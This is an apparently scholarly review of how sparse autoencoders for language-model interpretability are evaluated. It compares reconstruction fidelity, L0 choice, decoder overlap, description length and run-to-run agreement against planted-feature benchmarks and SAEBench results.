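*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) argues for stronger encoders, although the failure of matching pursuit might suggest that a simple one is safer. The amortisation gap is the difference between the code an autoencoder computes in one pass and the best code that a separate search could find in the same dictionary. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

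O'Neill and colleagues prove that the usual encoder can't give the correct value for every active feature when there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active at once. To be correct, the latent for feature 1 must give the same value whether feature 1 is active alone or together with feature 2. Before the cut-off, that value is a linear function of the input, so feature 2 must add exactly zero to it. The same holds for every pair of features, so each latent's encoder weights must be perpendicular to all features but its own. That is possible only if there are no more features than dimensions. Adding an offset or a threshold doesn't change the argument.

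For example, three features could have directions at 120° to each other in a plane, with an encoder that uses those same directions. When only feature 1 is active, at magnitude 1, the encoder gives 1 on its latent and −0.5 on the other two, and setting negative values to zero makes the result exactly right. When features 1 and 2 are both active at magnitude 1, the correct two latents fire, but each has a value of 0.5 instead of 1.

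The theorem is about exact values for every possible code. O'Neill and colleagues stress this when they compare it with earlier results, which show that simple encoders recover most codes when the codes are random. The theorem doesn't bound the size of the gap or prevent an encoder from detecting features well, so it is compatible with the probes' F1 of 0.974.

Their experiments show that the gap can matter. Most use 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly three features active and as many latents as features. To measure recovery of the codes, they correlated each latent's values with those of its matched feature.

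| What the method knows | Result |
|---|---|
| The true codes during training | An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units beat the standard one by about 0.1 |
| The true directions | An encoder with a hidden layer beat the standard one by nearly 10%, and a search for each input did best |
| Neither | Sparse coding, which searches for each input during training too, recovered codes over 10% better than the other methods and directions about 10% better than the standard autoencoder |

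The last row corresponds to an ordinary autoencoder. In that row, sparse coding also had a slightly lower reconstruction error at nearly every L0, so the rankings by reconstruction and by recovery agreed. Its advantage was largest where the k ln(N/k) rule predicts that recovery is possible. With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active, the gap in the first row was slightly larger. When some features were much more common than others, sparse coding still led, but by less.

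Some of that lead may come from the data. As in the test by Song and colleagues, about half of the coefficients are negative, which puts ReLU latents at a disadvantage against sparse coding. The encoders with a hidden layer end in the same kind of cut-off as the standard encoder, so the negative coefficients don't explain their advantage over it. The last row also uses only 1,024 training inputs, and O'Neill and colleagues didn't test TopK, JumpReLU or matching pursuit.

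A lack of room for improvement on *SynthSAEBench* does not seem to explain the opposite results. In 768 dimensions, a stronger encoder can improve little, because a linear reading already separates present from absent features. In 256 dimensions, about 50 absent features have higher readings than a typical active one. A search such as matching pursuit should help most there, but it recovered features worse than in 768 dimensions.

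A better explanation is that the two datasets differ in what a more powerful encoder can fit. In the data of O'Neill and colleagues, the dictionary is large enough for every feature and the input contains nothing else, so once a search has found the correct code, there is no error left to reduce. In *SynthSAEBench*, a large part of each input comes from features without a latent, so a more powerful encoder can keep reducing the error by fitting that part with latents that happen to overlap with it. The L1 penalty in sparse coding also discourages using another latent for a small gain in reconstruction. The version of matching pursuit that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested has no penalty and always takes all k steps, even on inputs with fewer than k active features.

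These explanations predict different results. If the narrow dictionary is the main cause, matching pursuit should recover features much better on *SynthSAEBench* with 16,384 latents, and sparse coding should lose its advantage on O'Neill and colleagues' data when given four latents instead of 16. If the missing penalty is the main cause, stopping matching pursuit once a step gains too little should help even at 4,096 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left out such a rule because it complicates training and earlier work hadn't shown a benefit.

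## Does the toy result carry over to language models?

The experiments with planted features support two claims. The general one is that, at equal L0, better reconstruction does not guarantee a better dictionary. One counterexample is enough to establish this, however artificial it is, and the 50-feature data provides one. The practical claim is that researchers who rank autoencoders for language models by fidelity are choosing worse ones. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so this claim needs an argument:

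1. A language model's activations are roughly sparse sums of directions.
2. The features behind those directions are correlated and nested.
3. Researchers train autoencoders at an L0 below the true one.
4. So, at a fixed L0, the autoencoder with the best fidelity often doesn't have the best latents.

### Are activations sparse sums of directions?

Activations have some sparse structure. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a BatchTopK autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B explained 85% of the variance at an L0 of 160. An autoencoder with the same number of directions, fixed at random, explained 43%. Training therefore finds directions that fit the data better than random ones, although this doesn't show that each one is a feature.

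The best objection is that some features aren't single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite Engels and colleagues, who found that language models store some concepts in circles. Suppose a model stores the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle. One dictionary could have a latent for each day and use one per input. Another could have four latents, pointing both ways along two axes of the plane, and reconstruct the same points exactly with one or two per input. If the model computes with the angle, neither dictionary contains the unit it uses, and there is no planted direction to score them against.

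Chanin and Garriga-Alonso study only features that are directions, and reply that autoencoders fail even then. That is a fair reply about whether autoencoders fail, but not about how to rank them, because neither side has a standard for ranking when features are circular. The case for ranking by fidelity also assumed that activations are sparse sums of directions, so dropping that assumption doesn't support it.

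### Correlated and nested features

The easiest premise to accept is that features in language models are correlated. On the token "Canada", Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would expect features such as "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun", and some of these nearly always occur with others. Features for "Harry Potter" and "French poetry" almost never occur together. The first-letter experiments also showed absorption, which nested features cause.

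Some evidence suggests that latents mix features in a real model too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected training activations onto the latents' directions in BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. If a latent contains pieces of many features, most inputs should have a noticeable positive or negative projection onto it. The projections were widely spread at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and much closer to zero at 200, as the toy data would suggest. But latents for broad, common features would also have large projections, so the spread alone doesn't prove mixing.

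Nobody has measured how strong the correlations are between features in language models. The five-feature experiments used correlations of 0.4, while on the large synthetic benchmark, stronger random correlations lowered F1 only slightly. We can therefore use the premise to predict the direction of the errors but not their size.

### Do researchers train below the true L0?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens for each and three random seeds per L0. They scored the autoencoders on more than 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a simple classifier must recognise a labelled concept, such as the language of a text, from the values of a few latents. On both models the scores peaked at an L0 of about 200. Just below that value, the overlap between latents' directions began to rise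 sharply.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they estimated the right L0 to be 200 to 250. They then looked up the public autoencoders listed both in SAELens, a software library, and on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Most of those with a reported L0 had one below 100.

The comparison is rough because the public autoencoders come from many models, layers and widths, while the estimate of 200 comes from three layers of one model and one layer of another. Narrower dictionaries also need a lower L0, as the experiment with 25 latents for 50 features showed.

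Sparse probing scores may also peak above the true L0. Chanin compared sparse probing with the planted features on synthetic data and found that probing scores followed the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) more closely than they followed F1. A probe can set its own threshold for each latent, so it can ignore weak false firings. MCC often stays high when L0 is too high, so probing scores may too.

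Other tasks favour other values. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven architectures, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000, and scored them on eight measures. One measure, RAVEL, tests whether swapping latent values can change one fact, such as making the model place Paris in Japan, without changing others, such as the language spoken there. Another, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), tests whether switching off the latents for one class damages only that class's classifier.

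| Score | L0 that suits it |
|---|---|
| Human interpretability | Often lower |
| Sparse probing in *SAEBench*, five datasets | Moderate |
| RAVEL and TPP | Above 400 |
| Reconstruction and low absorption | Higher |
| Compromise recommended by Karvonen and colleagues | 50 to 150 |
| Sparse probing by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, over 100 tasks | About 200 |

This spread makes 200 an uncertain estimate, but it doesn't prove that no L0 is correct, since MCC and F1 favour different values even on data with a known true L0. An L0 of 20 is too low by either recommendation, but an L0 of 90 is too low by only one. The difference matters for published comparisons because Karvonen and colleagues advise testing new methods at L0 values from 20 to 200. If the right value is about 200, nearly all of that range is too low.

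### Is there a true L0 at all?

In synthetic data, the experimenter decides which features are present, so the true L0 is exact. In a language model, some features may be so weakly present that whether to count them is arbitrary. Suppose 400 features are present on an input, with magnitudes exponentially distributed with mean 1, so weak features are the most common.

| Strongest features kept | Magnitude of the weakest one kept | Share of total squared magnitude lost |
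|---|---|---|
| 362 | 0.1 | 0.02% |
| 243 | 0.5 | 1.4% |
| 147 | 1.0 | 8% |

The true L0 is 400, but an autoencoder with an L0 of 362 would reconstruct almost as well, and one with an L0 of 243 only slightly worse. A plot of reconstruction error against L0 would therefore show no sharp bend, or knee, at 400. This may be one reason why Cunningham and colleagues saw no knee in 2023.

It also changes how much harm a low L0 does. A feature without an active latent pulls on other latents in proportion to its magnitude. If half of the active features have no active latent, their average magnitude is 0.31 in this example, compared with 0.88 in data like the 50-feature set, where every magnitude is close to 1. The toy data therefore probably exaggerates the damage from a given shortfall in L0. Some pull remains, though, so an L0 far below the number of strong features should still cause mixing.

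A single L0 also can't suit every latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspected that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most projections were even closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, but a second group of very large ones appeared. Whether an L0 is too low therefore depends partly on the latent.

### Where fidelity and practical scores disagree

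*SAEBench* tests the conclusion more directly, because it compares fidelity with other scores on the same autoencoders. The comparisons below are for Gemma 2 2B, with fidelity measured as loss recovered. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data that confounds profession with gender, and measure how much of the bias goes away when they switch off a few latents. P-annealing gradually changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training.

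| Comparison | Fidelity | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka against TopK and BatchTopK | Worse | Better on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, mainly at L0 values of 40 to 200 |
| P-annealing against gated | Worse | Better on absorption |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty against the rest | Worst | Worst on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, but best on single-latent probing with L0 above 200 |
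| Wider against narrower dictionaries | Better | Worse on absorption and SCR, except for Matryoshka, which barely changes on absorption and improves on SCR |

The ReLU autoencoder's rank on fidelity matches its rank on most other scores, but the Matryoshka autoencoder's does not. The disagreement is largest at low L0, as the toy results would predict. Below an L0 of 100, the architectures differ clearly in fidelity, with BatchTopK first and Matryoshka fifth of seven. Between 100 and 500, most of them have about equal fidelity, and above 200 Matryoshka often loses its advantage on the other scores.

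However, some of those scores are unreliable. When Chanin tested them on synthetic data, an autoencoder with perfect latents scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones, and TPP at its standard setting did not correlate with MCC. Chanin recommends using neither. Without them, the evidence for Matryoshka's advantage comes from RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption, and Matryoshka training by design removes much of the incentive for absorption. Karvonen and colleagues also report that architectures differ only slightly on sparse probing.

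The choice of labels could favour Matryoshka as well. The labelled concepts, such as professions, sentiment and first letters, are general, and the Matryoshka loss favours general features. An autoencoder that correctly captured thousands of specific features would get little credit for them. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR didn't appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M, which may represent these concepts too weakly for the test to work.

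*SAEBench* is therefore good evidence that fidelity doesn't predict usefulness, and weaker evidence that the autoencoders with better reconstruction have less accurate latents.

### Matching pursuit on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded from synthetic data that matching pursuit exploits overlap between features. If it does the same on language models, its dictionaries should contain more overlap than those of other sparse autoencoders.

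*From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that the toy result carries over to language models. It measures overlap with the Babel score, which sums the overlaps between one direction and the others it overlaps most. On language-model embeddings, matching pursuit dictionaries scored higher than those of standard and TopK autoencoders, but the latents that matching pursuit chose for a single input overlapped less.

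Neither finding shows whether the latents are right. Matching pursuit naturally avoids picking similar latents for the same input because it chooses them one after another. The higher overlap in the whole dictionary could come from fitting chance overlaps or from real nested concepts that share a direction. *SAEBench* can't settle this because its seven architectures don't include matching pursuit.

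### Partly random autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks*, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions in which one part can't learn freely. They reasoned that if the usual metrics detect real features, the trained autoencoders should score much higher. The results below are for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 160. Probing uses a single latent, and editing is measured by the RAVEL score.

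| Version | What stays random | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each direction keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | All directions, drawn to match the covariance of the activations | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | All encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

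*Sanity Checks* concludes that current scores can't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. The small gaps support this, but the baselines are less random than they sound. Probing depends only on when latents fire and how strongly. The encoder determines both, and the frozen-decoder baseline trains its encoder normally, so the relevant baseline for probing is the one with a frozen encoder. That baseline scores 0.64, close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got by probing the model's own neurons at that layer, so training does add something.

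The soft-frozen decoder can still learn directions that partly match features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is less than a one in 10³¹⁵ chance that any latent can move far enough to match a given feature exactly, but a partial match is easy. A latent that starts at a random direction u, perpendicular to a feature g, can move to 0.8u + 0.6g. Its cosine with the feature is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Because the encoder is unrestricted, the latent can also fire exactly when the feature is present. It would then count as interpretable and perhaps work for editing, although it would miss the threshold of 0.8 that Korznikov and colleagues used for recovery on synthetic data.

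The case for random-like dictionaries also relies on a JumpReLU autoencoder that reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training, when its directions had barely moved. Its final explained variance was 0.86. The measurements of movement cover only the first tenth of training, so they don't show where the directions ended up.

The results give evidence both for and against ranking autoencoders by fidelity. Explained variance was the best of these scores at telling a trained autoencoder from a partly random one. Across three layers of two models, the fully trained autoencoders had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, but significantly higher probing scores in only 21 and editing scores in only 20. However, the soft-frozen versions matched the explained variance of a fully trained ReLU autoencoder. Ranking by explained variance would treat the two as equal,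 although the soft-frozen one can't contain the network's directions except by extraordinary luck. Shrinkage in the ReLU autoencoder may explain part of this match.

### If autoencoders fail on easy data, is there any hope on real data?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting "would only increase the difficulty", because three of their four architectures failed even with independent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly see no reason to expect autoencoders that mix perpendicular features to do better when features overlap, as they do in superposition.

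This kind of argument works only if the real data is at least as hard as the toy data in every respect that matters. It is convincing for superposition alone, since perpendicular features are easier for the encoder, and the five-feature test with overlapping directions gave the same pattern with more noise. It is less convincing for the data in *Sanity Checks*. That data has 32 features per dimension, matching the 32 latents per dimension in the Gemma autoencoders, but it has only 100 dimensions, so its features are much more crowded. The table repeats the earlier calculation for Gemma, assuming equal magnitudes, random directions and an L0 of 160.

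| | Synthetic data | Gemma 2 2B, 73,728 features | Gemma 2 2B, a billion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 100 | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| Active features | 20 | 160 | 160 |
| k ln(N/k), divided by the dimensions | 1.01 | 0.43 | 1.09 |
| Absent features that read above a typical active one | 40 | 5 | About 70,000 |

The synthetic data is much harder than real activations in this respect if Gemma has about as many features as the autoencoder has latents, but easier if Gemma has a billion. Nobody knows which number is closer to the truth, and many of a billion features might be too rare to matter. Real activations are harder in other ways, because they contain nested concepts and circular features and their true L0 is unknown. So a method's success or failure on the synthetic data doesn't imply the same result on Gemma.

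TopK recovered 99.9% of the planted features when all were equally common, yet on Gemma the partly random TopK autoencoders scored nearly as well as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success was an artefact of the synthetic setup. But they have no measure of recovery on Gemma, and by their own argument, the scores they do have don't show whether features were recovered, so TopK might recover features well there too.

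### Labels in place of planted features

A compromise is to use models for which researchers know some of the answers. Chanin mentions two attempts from 2024. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues evaluated autoencoders on models that play Othello and chess. Each board position is known, so researchers can check whether a latent fires exactly when, say, there is a knight on F3. Makelov, Lange and Nanda used labels to compute supervised dictionaries for a task in which a language model must work out who receives something, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

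A supervised dictionary is the closest substitute for a ground-truth autoencoder in a language model. To repeat the toy comparison on real activations, one can hold the supervised dictionary and a trained sparse autoencoder to the same L0 and check whether the autoencoder reconstructs better but matches the labelled directions worse. The autoencoder should reconstruct better at low L0, and its advantage should shrink as L0 rises.

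Tests that use labels depend on researchers choosing the right ones. An Othello model might track "my disc" and "your disc" instead of black and white. An autoencoder with the right latents would then score badly on labels for colour. Labels also cover only a small part of what a general language model represents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen et al.) acknowledges this limit, as its labelled tests examine only a fraction of each autoencoder's latents. Labels for a board game can come closer to covering everything the model represents, but the game's small, tidy set of facts makes it less like language.

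### What fidelity is still good for

Whatever an autoencoder doesn't reconstruct, its latents can't explain. This matters most in circuit analysis, where researchers trace how parts of a model produce an output. Suppose v is the direction in which a change to the activation x most affects the output. The activation's contribution splits into

v·x = f₁(v·d₁) + f₂(v·d₂) + … + v·b + v·(x − x̂)

Every term belongs to a latent or to the fixed offset except the last, which belongs to the error and has no interpretation. Even at an explained variance of 85%, the error vector is typically √0.15, or 39%, as long as the activation's distance from its average. If v lines up with the error, the most important part of the circuit is missing. The missing part can matter a great deal, since GPT-4's predictions got worse when it ran on reconstructed activations.

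Fidelity is also easy to measure precisely. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each and found that only seven of 34 scores differed reliably between the variants. Four of the seven were measures of reconstruction, and mean squared error separated autoencoders most clearly of all the scores. But a precise score can still be biased towards mixed latents, and its low noise would make that bias hard to notice.

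Karvonen and colleagues call the sparsity–fidelity curve "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating autoencoders. The toy results show that requiring a minimum fidelity is safe only at an L0 where the correct dictionary could meet it. At an L0 of 5, the 50-feature ground-truth autoencoder would have failed any fidelity test that the mixed autoencoder only just passed, but at an L0 of 11 it would have passed easily.

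## Choosing an autoencoder without ground truth

Someone who trains a sparse autoencoder on a language model has to choose its width, L0 and architecture without a list of true features to check against. Researchers have proposed several proxy metrics that don't require such a list. Planted features show when choosing by one of these metrics leads to the right dictionary and when it doesn't.

### Overlap between decoder directions

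When latents mix features, several of them usually take on pieces of the same feature, so their directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure this with the decoder pairwise cosine similarity, the average overlap over all pairs of latents:

c_dec = 2/(h(h − 1)) × Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

where h is the number of latents and the sum runs over all pairs i < j. On their 50-feature data, with five runs at each L0, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. JumpReLU autoencoders gave the same minimum. With only 25 latents, the minimum moved to 7.6, the L0 of the 25 most common features. When the researchers squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions, so that the features themselves overlapped, the minimum was still roughly at 11.

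They also prove that mixing raises the score. Their theorem assumes h perpendicular features f₁, …, f_h, each with its own latent, and one more feature g, perpendicular to the others, that has no latent. In the mixed dictionary, latent i points along √(1 − γᵢ²) fᵢ + γᵢ g, so latents i and j have a cosine of γᵢγⱼ. The clean dictionary scores 0, and the mixed one scores above 0 if at least two latents contain some of g.

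The proof depends on the features being perpendicular. In a language model they overlap by chance, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that systematic mixing typically outweighs this overlap. This is true only when the mixing is strong. Random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.017. If every latent contained the same feature with γ = 0.1, c_dec would rise by about 11%, but with γ = 0.03 it would rise by only 0.1%. If 10% of the latents contained the feature, only 1% of the pairs would change. c_dec should therefore detect heavy, widespread mixing but miss light mixing.

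In the colour and shape example, each of the nine composites shares its colour with two others and its shape with two more. Its cosine is 0.5 with those four and 0 with the other four, so c_dec is 0.25. The six atomic latents have a c_dec of 0, so choosing the lowest score selects the planted dictionary. But if the experimenter had planted the nine objects as features, the correct dictionary would score 0.25, and the same rule would select the six colour and shape latents instead. The score can't distinguish overlap created by training from overlap that the network really has.

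This matters less when choosing L0 at one width and architecture, because overlap between true features should add a similar amount to c_dec at every L0. It matters more when comparing architectures, because a method like OrtSAE, which penalises similar directions, lowers c_dec directly, whether or not it recovers more features.

On language models, the curves don't always have a clear minimum. Llama 3.2 1B had one, but layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B had a long, shallow valley with an elbow at its low end, near an L0 of 200, where sparse probing performance also peaked. On layer 12, the minimum was around 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that the score is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at finding the best one, and that it tracks probing performance less closely at high L0. They recommend using it alongside other signals. It may be the only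 practical signal for models of biology or chemistry, where nobody has built labelled probing tasks.

They also tried to adjust L0 automatically during training by following the slope of c_dec. This worked on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. Just above the right L0, the c_dec curve is nearly flat, and c_dec changes only many steps after L0 does, so the adjustment can easily overshoot to L0 values that permanently damage latents.

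### Description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an autoencoder as a way of sending activations in two parts. The sender transmits the latent values for every input and, once, the decoder that turns them back into activations. Among autoencoders whose error stays below a chosen tolerance, the best one needs the fewest bits. With enough inputs, the one-off cost of the decoder hardly matters. Naming an active latent takes log₂ h bits and sending its value takes B bits, so without the decoder an upper limit on the bits per input is about

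L0 × (B + log₂ h)

An autoencoder for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value needs about 1,405 bits to describe an activation. Sending the 768 neurons directly at the same precision takes 5,376. An autoencoder with one latent for every possible 128-token text could have an L0 of 1, but identifying the active latent would take about 2,000 bits. Unlike L0, description length therefore penalises an extremely wide dictionary. (The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last autoencoder because it multiplies the two terms in the formula instead of adding them.)

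The tolerance is needed because the shortest code would otherwise send nothing. But it also means that description length can't pick an L0 for a given width, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, because each L0 gives a different error at that width. The method can only compare combinations of width and L0 that reach about the same error.

Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders by description length on images of handwritten digits, training BatchTopK autoencoders to a test error of 0.015. Narrow autoencoders with a high L0 learned small fragments or dense patterns, and wide ones with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits. The autoencoder with the shortest description learned pen strokes, which many digits share. This result is sensible, but the images have no planted features to check it against.

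A loose tolerance brings back the low-L0 problem. In the 50-feature data, the mixed dictionary reaches an error of 2.73 with five latents, while the planted one needs about seven, so at that tolerance the mixed dictionary takes fewer bits. The planted dictionary takes fewer bits only when the tolerance is close to zero.

For a finer estimate, Ayonrinde and colleagues add up the entropy of each latent, the average number of bits needed to send its value. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs with a fixed magnitude. If they are independent, separate latents need 0.94 bits per input. Adding a third latent for the combination lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the total to 0.95 bits, so a sparsity penalty would favour the extra latent but minimising description length would not. If A and B instead occur together on 5% of inputs, a correlation of 0.44, the combination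 latent lowers the total to 0.86 bits, so minimising description length favours it even though the planted features are still A and B.

Colours and shapes are independent of each other, yet here too the composite latents need fewer bits than the atomic ones, 4.53 against 5.51. The colours exclude one another, and a code that sends each latent separately wastes bits on combinations that never occur. A code that took the exclusions into account would need log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits with either dictionary, so the difference arises because the separate code ignores dependence between latents.

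The composite decoder has three more directions than the atomic one, so sending it takes about 16,000 more bits in 768 dimensions at 7 bits per number. The composite dictionary's shorter codes make up for this after about 16,500 inputs. Training sets are far larger than that, so the composite dictionary still needs fewer bits in total.

### L0 from near-perpendicular directions

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, choose the number of active latents separately for each input. If the active directions are perpendicular, then by Pythagoras the squared length of an activation equals the sum of the squared latent values. Their rule therefore keeps the largest latents, with the number set so that the length of the code f best matches the length of the activation x. During training, an extra loss term (‖f‖ −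 ‖x‖)² penalizes any difference between the two lengths.

For directions that overlap by at most ε, they prove that

‖x‖²/(1 + ε(h − 1)) ≤ ‖f‖² ≤ ‖x‖²/(1 − ε(h − 1))

The upper limit exists only if ε(h − 1) is below 1. Their GPT-2 autoencoders have 12,288 latents, so ε would have to be under 0.00008. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the theorem gives no upper limit in practice.

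The approximation can still be good, because chance overlaps have both signs and mostly cancel. For random directions, the two squared lengths typically differ by about 5%. Overlaps between related features that share a direction don't cancel. If 50 features are active at magnitude 1 and every pair overlaps by 0.2, the squared length of the activation is 540 instead of 50, and the rule would activate far too many latents.

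Matching the length of the code to the length of the activation also can't detect composite latents. The activation for a red circle has length 1.41, and its code has the same length whether one composite latent fires at 1.41 or two atomic latents each fire at 1.

In the experiments, the rule replaced the choice of L0 with the choice of a weight for the extra loss term. On layer 6 of GPT-2, L0 ranged from 315 to 2,344 depending on that weight. At the recommended weight, L0 was between 2,037 and 2,104 on the three layers tested, although the activations have only 768 dimensions. The reconstruction error on layer 6 at that weight was 0.000164, while BatchTopK reached 0.000165 with half as many active latents. Lee and colleagues compared the methods only by reconstruction and tested no planted features, so their results are weak evidence about the right L0.

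### Agreement between training runs

If an autoencoder finds real features, a second one trained on the same activations from different random starting weights (a different seed) should find them too, but often it doesn't. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, autoencoders with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction. Their toy tests partly support this, since recovery of planted features and agreement between runs fell together when the dictionary was too small.

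Agreement between decoders can reveal unfinished training when reconstruction fidelity does not. In Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, the reconstruction loss on a small arithmetic model levelled off within 20 passes through the data, but decoder agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and ended at 0.73, or 2.44 times the level of random dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 workshop paper, also reports that, when computing power is limited, reconstruction can look converged while the similarity between decoders is within 1.5% of the level of random dictionaries.

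The random level matters because any latent has a fairly close neighbour in a large dictionary by chance. Among 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the average cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbour is about 0.1, and it is higher in smaller models. The workshop paper therefore recommends reporting agreement relative to random dictionaries, along with reconstruction, agreement between latents' activations on new data, and a check against known features or a downstream task.

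Low agreement between runs doesn't always mean that the latents are bad. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none.

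Blanking unstable latents did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than blanking stable ones, even when four times as many were blanked to make up for their lower firing rate. The unstable latents weren't noise, though, because they covered nearly the same lower-dimensional part of the space in every run, even as their individual directions differed. In a synthetic test with planted features confined to a few dimensions, the autoencoders also found the right subspace but not the individual features. Some disagreement between runs may therefore mean that the data don't determine a single set of directions.

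High agreement doesn't prove recovery either, because every run can make the same mistake. In the nested pair, a method that reliably absorbs finds the same two latents each time, so its runs agree perfectly, but their mean correlation coefficient with the planted features is 0.85. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In its model, the sparse reconstruction objective itself causes features to merge and split, so changing the seed wouldn't prevent it.

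Changing the training method can also raise agreement. *Aligned Training* (2026) requires the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to be 1, which leaves fewer possible solutions. With this constraint, decoders trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B agreed more across seeds. Higher agreement is useful for reproducibility, but starting both runs from the same weights would also raise agreement without improving recovery.

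Neither c_dec nor decoder agreement tests the encoder. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* points out that exact reconstruction with a correct dictionary doesn't guarantee correct latent values. In an earlier example, the decoder had the planted directions and the reconstruction error was zero, but the strongest feature's latent was 0.2 instead of 1. An autoencoder chosen from decoders alone needs a separate check of when its latents fire.

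### Scores on labelled tasks

Sparse probing does test when latents fire, but its result depends on the labels and on how many latents the probe may use. With one latent, a probe for "red" has an F1 of 1 on the atomic dictionary and 0.5 on the composites. For "red circle", the two scores swap. With three latents, both dictionaries can identify either label perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let their probes on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B use 16 latents, which is enough for a probe to score well even when a feature is split across several latents.

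These scores also vary between runs. *SynthSAEBench* describes the task scores of *SAEBench* as too noisy to evaluate small improvements in architecture. By a standard rule of thumb, if the spread between seeds is as large as the gap between two methods, a researcher needs about 16 runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, or about four if the spread is half the gap.

The table applies the proxies to two examples with known answers. It assumes that every training run finds the same dictionary.

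| Score | Colours and shapes: atomic / composite | Nested pair: planted / absorbing |
|---|---|---|
| c_dec (lower is better) | 0 / 0.25 | 0 / 0.71 |
| Description length in bits per input (lower is better) | 5.51 / 4.53 | 1.69 / 1.44 |
| Gap between length of code and length of activation | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Agreement between runs | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| F1 of the best single latent for a colour or for the parent | 1 / 0.5 | 1 / 0.67 |

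Only c_dec and single-latent probing pick the planted dictionary in both examples, c_dec because the features are perpendicular and probing because the labels match the planted features. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a code that sends a child's latent only when its parent is active. This would shorten the code for the planted nested pair to 1.37 bits and reverse that result, but only if the sender already knows which feature is the parent.

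### A selection procedure

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole. Some of its steps have experimental support, and others are judgement.

1. Screen training methods on synthetic data. Training one autoencoder on the *SynthSAEBench* data takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single high-end graphics processor, so five architectures at seven L0 values take about ten hours. The researcher should vary the overlap, the hierarchy and the number of features, and drop methods that recover features poorly throughout. This step is partly tested. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, matching pursuit reconstructs well and scores poorly on *SAEBench* tasks, as it did on synthetic data, and Matryoshka shows the opposite pattern in both places. But they knew those results when they built the benchmark, and another group ranked the architectures differently on the same data. Screening can reasonably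 eliminate a method, but the evidence doesn't support using it to pick a winner. They too recommend validating promising methods on language models.

2. Sweep L0 at the intended width, with several seeds per value, starting well above the expected optimum. Values on the steep, low-L0 side of the c_dec curve can go. Sparse probing can then narrow down the rest, if labels exist. Experiments on toy data and on a few layers of two small language models support this step. The sweep has to be repeated for each width, because narrower dictionaries need a lower L0. How finely to space the values is a matter of judgement.

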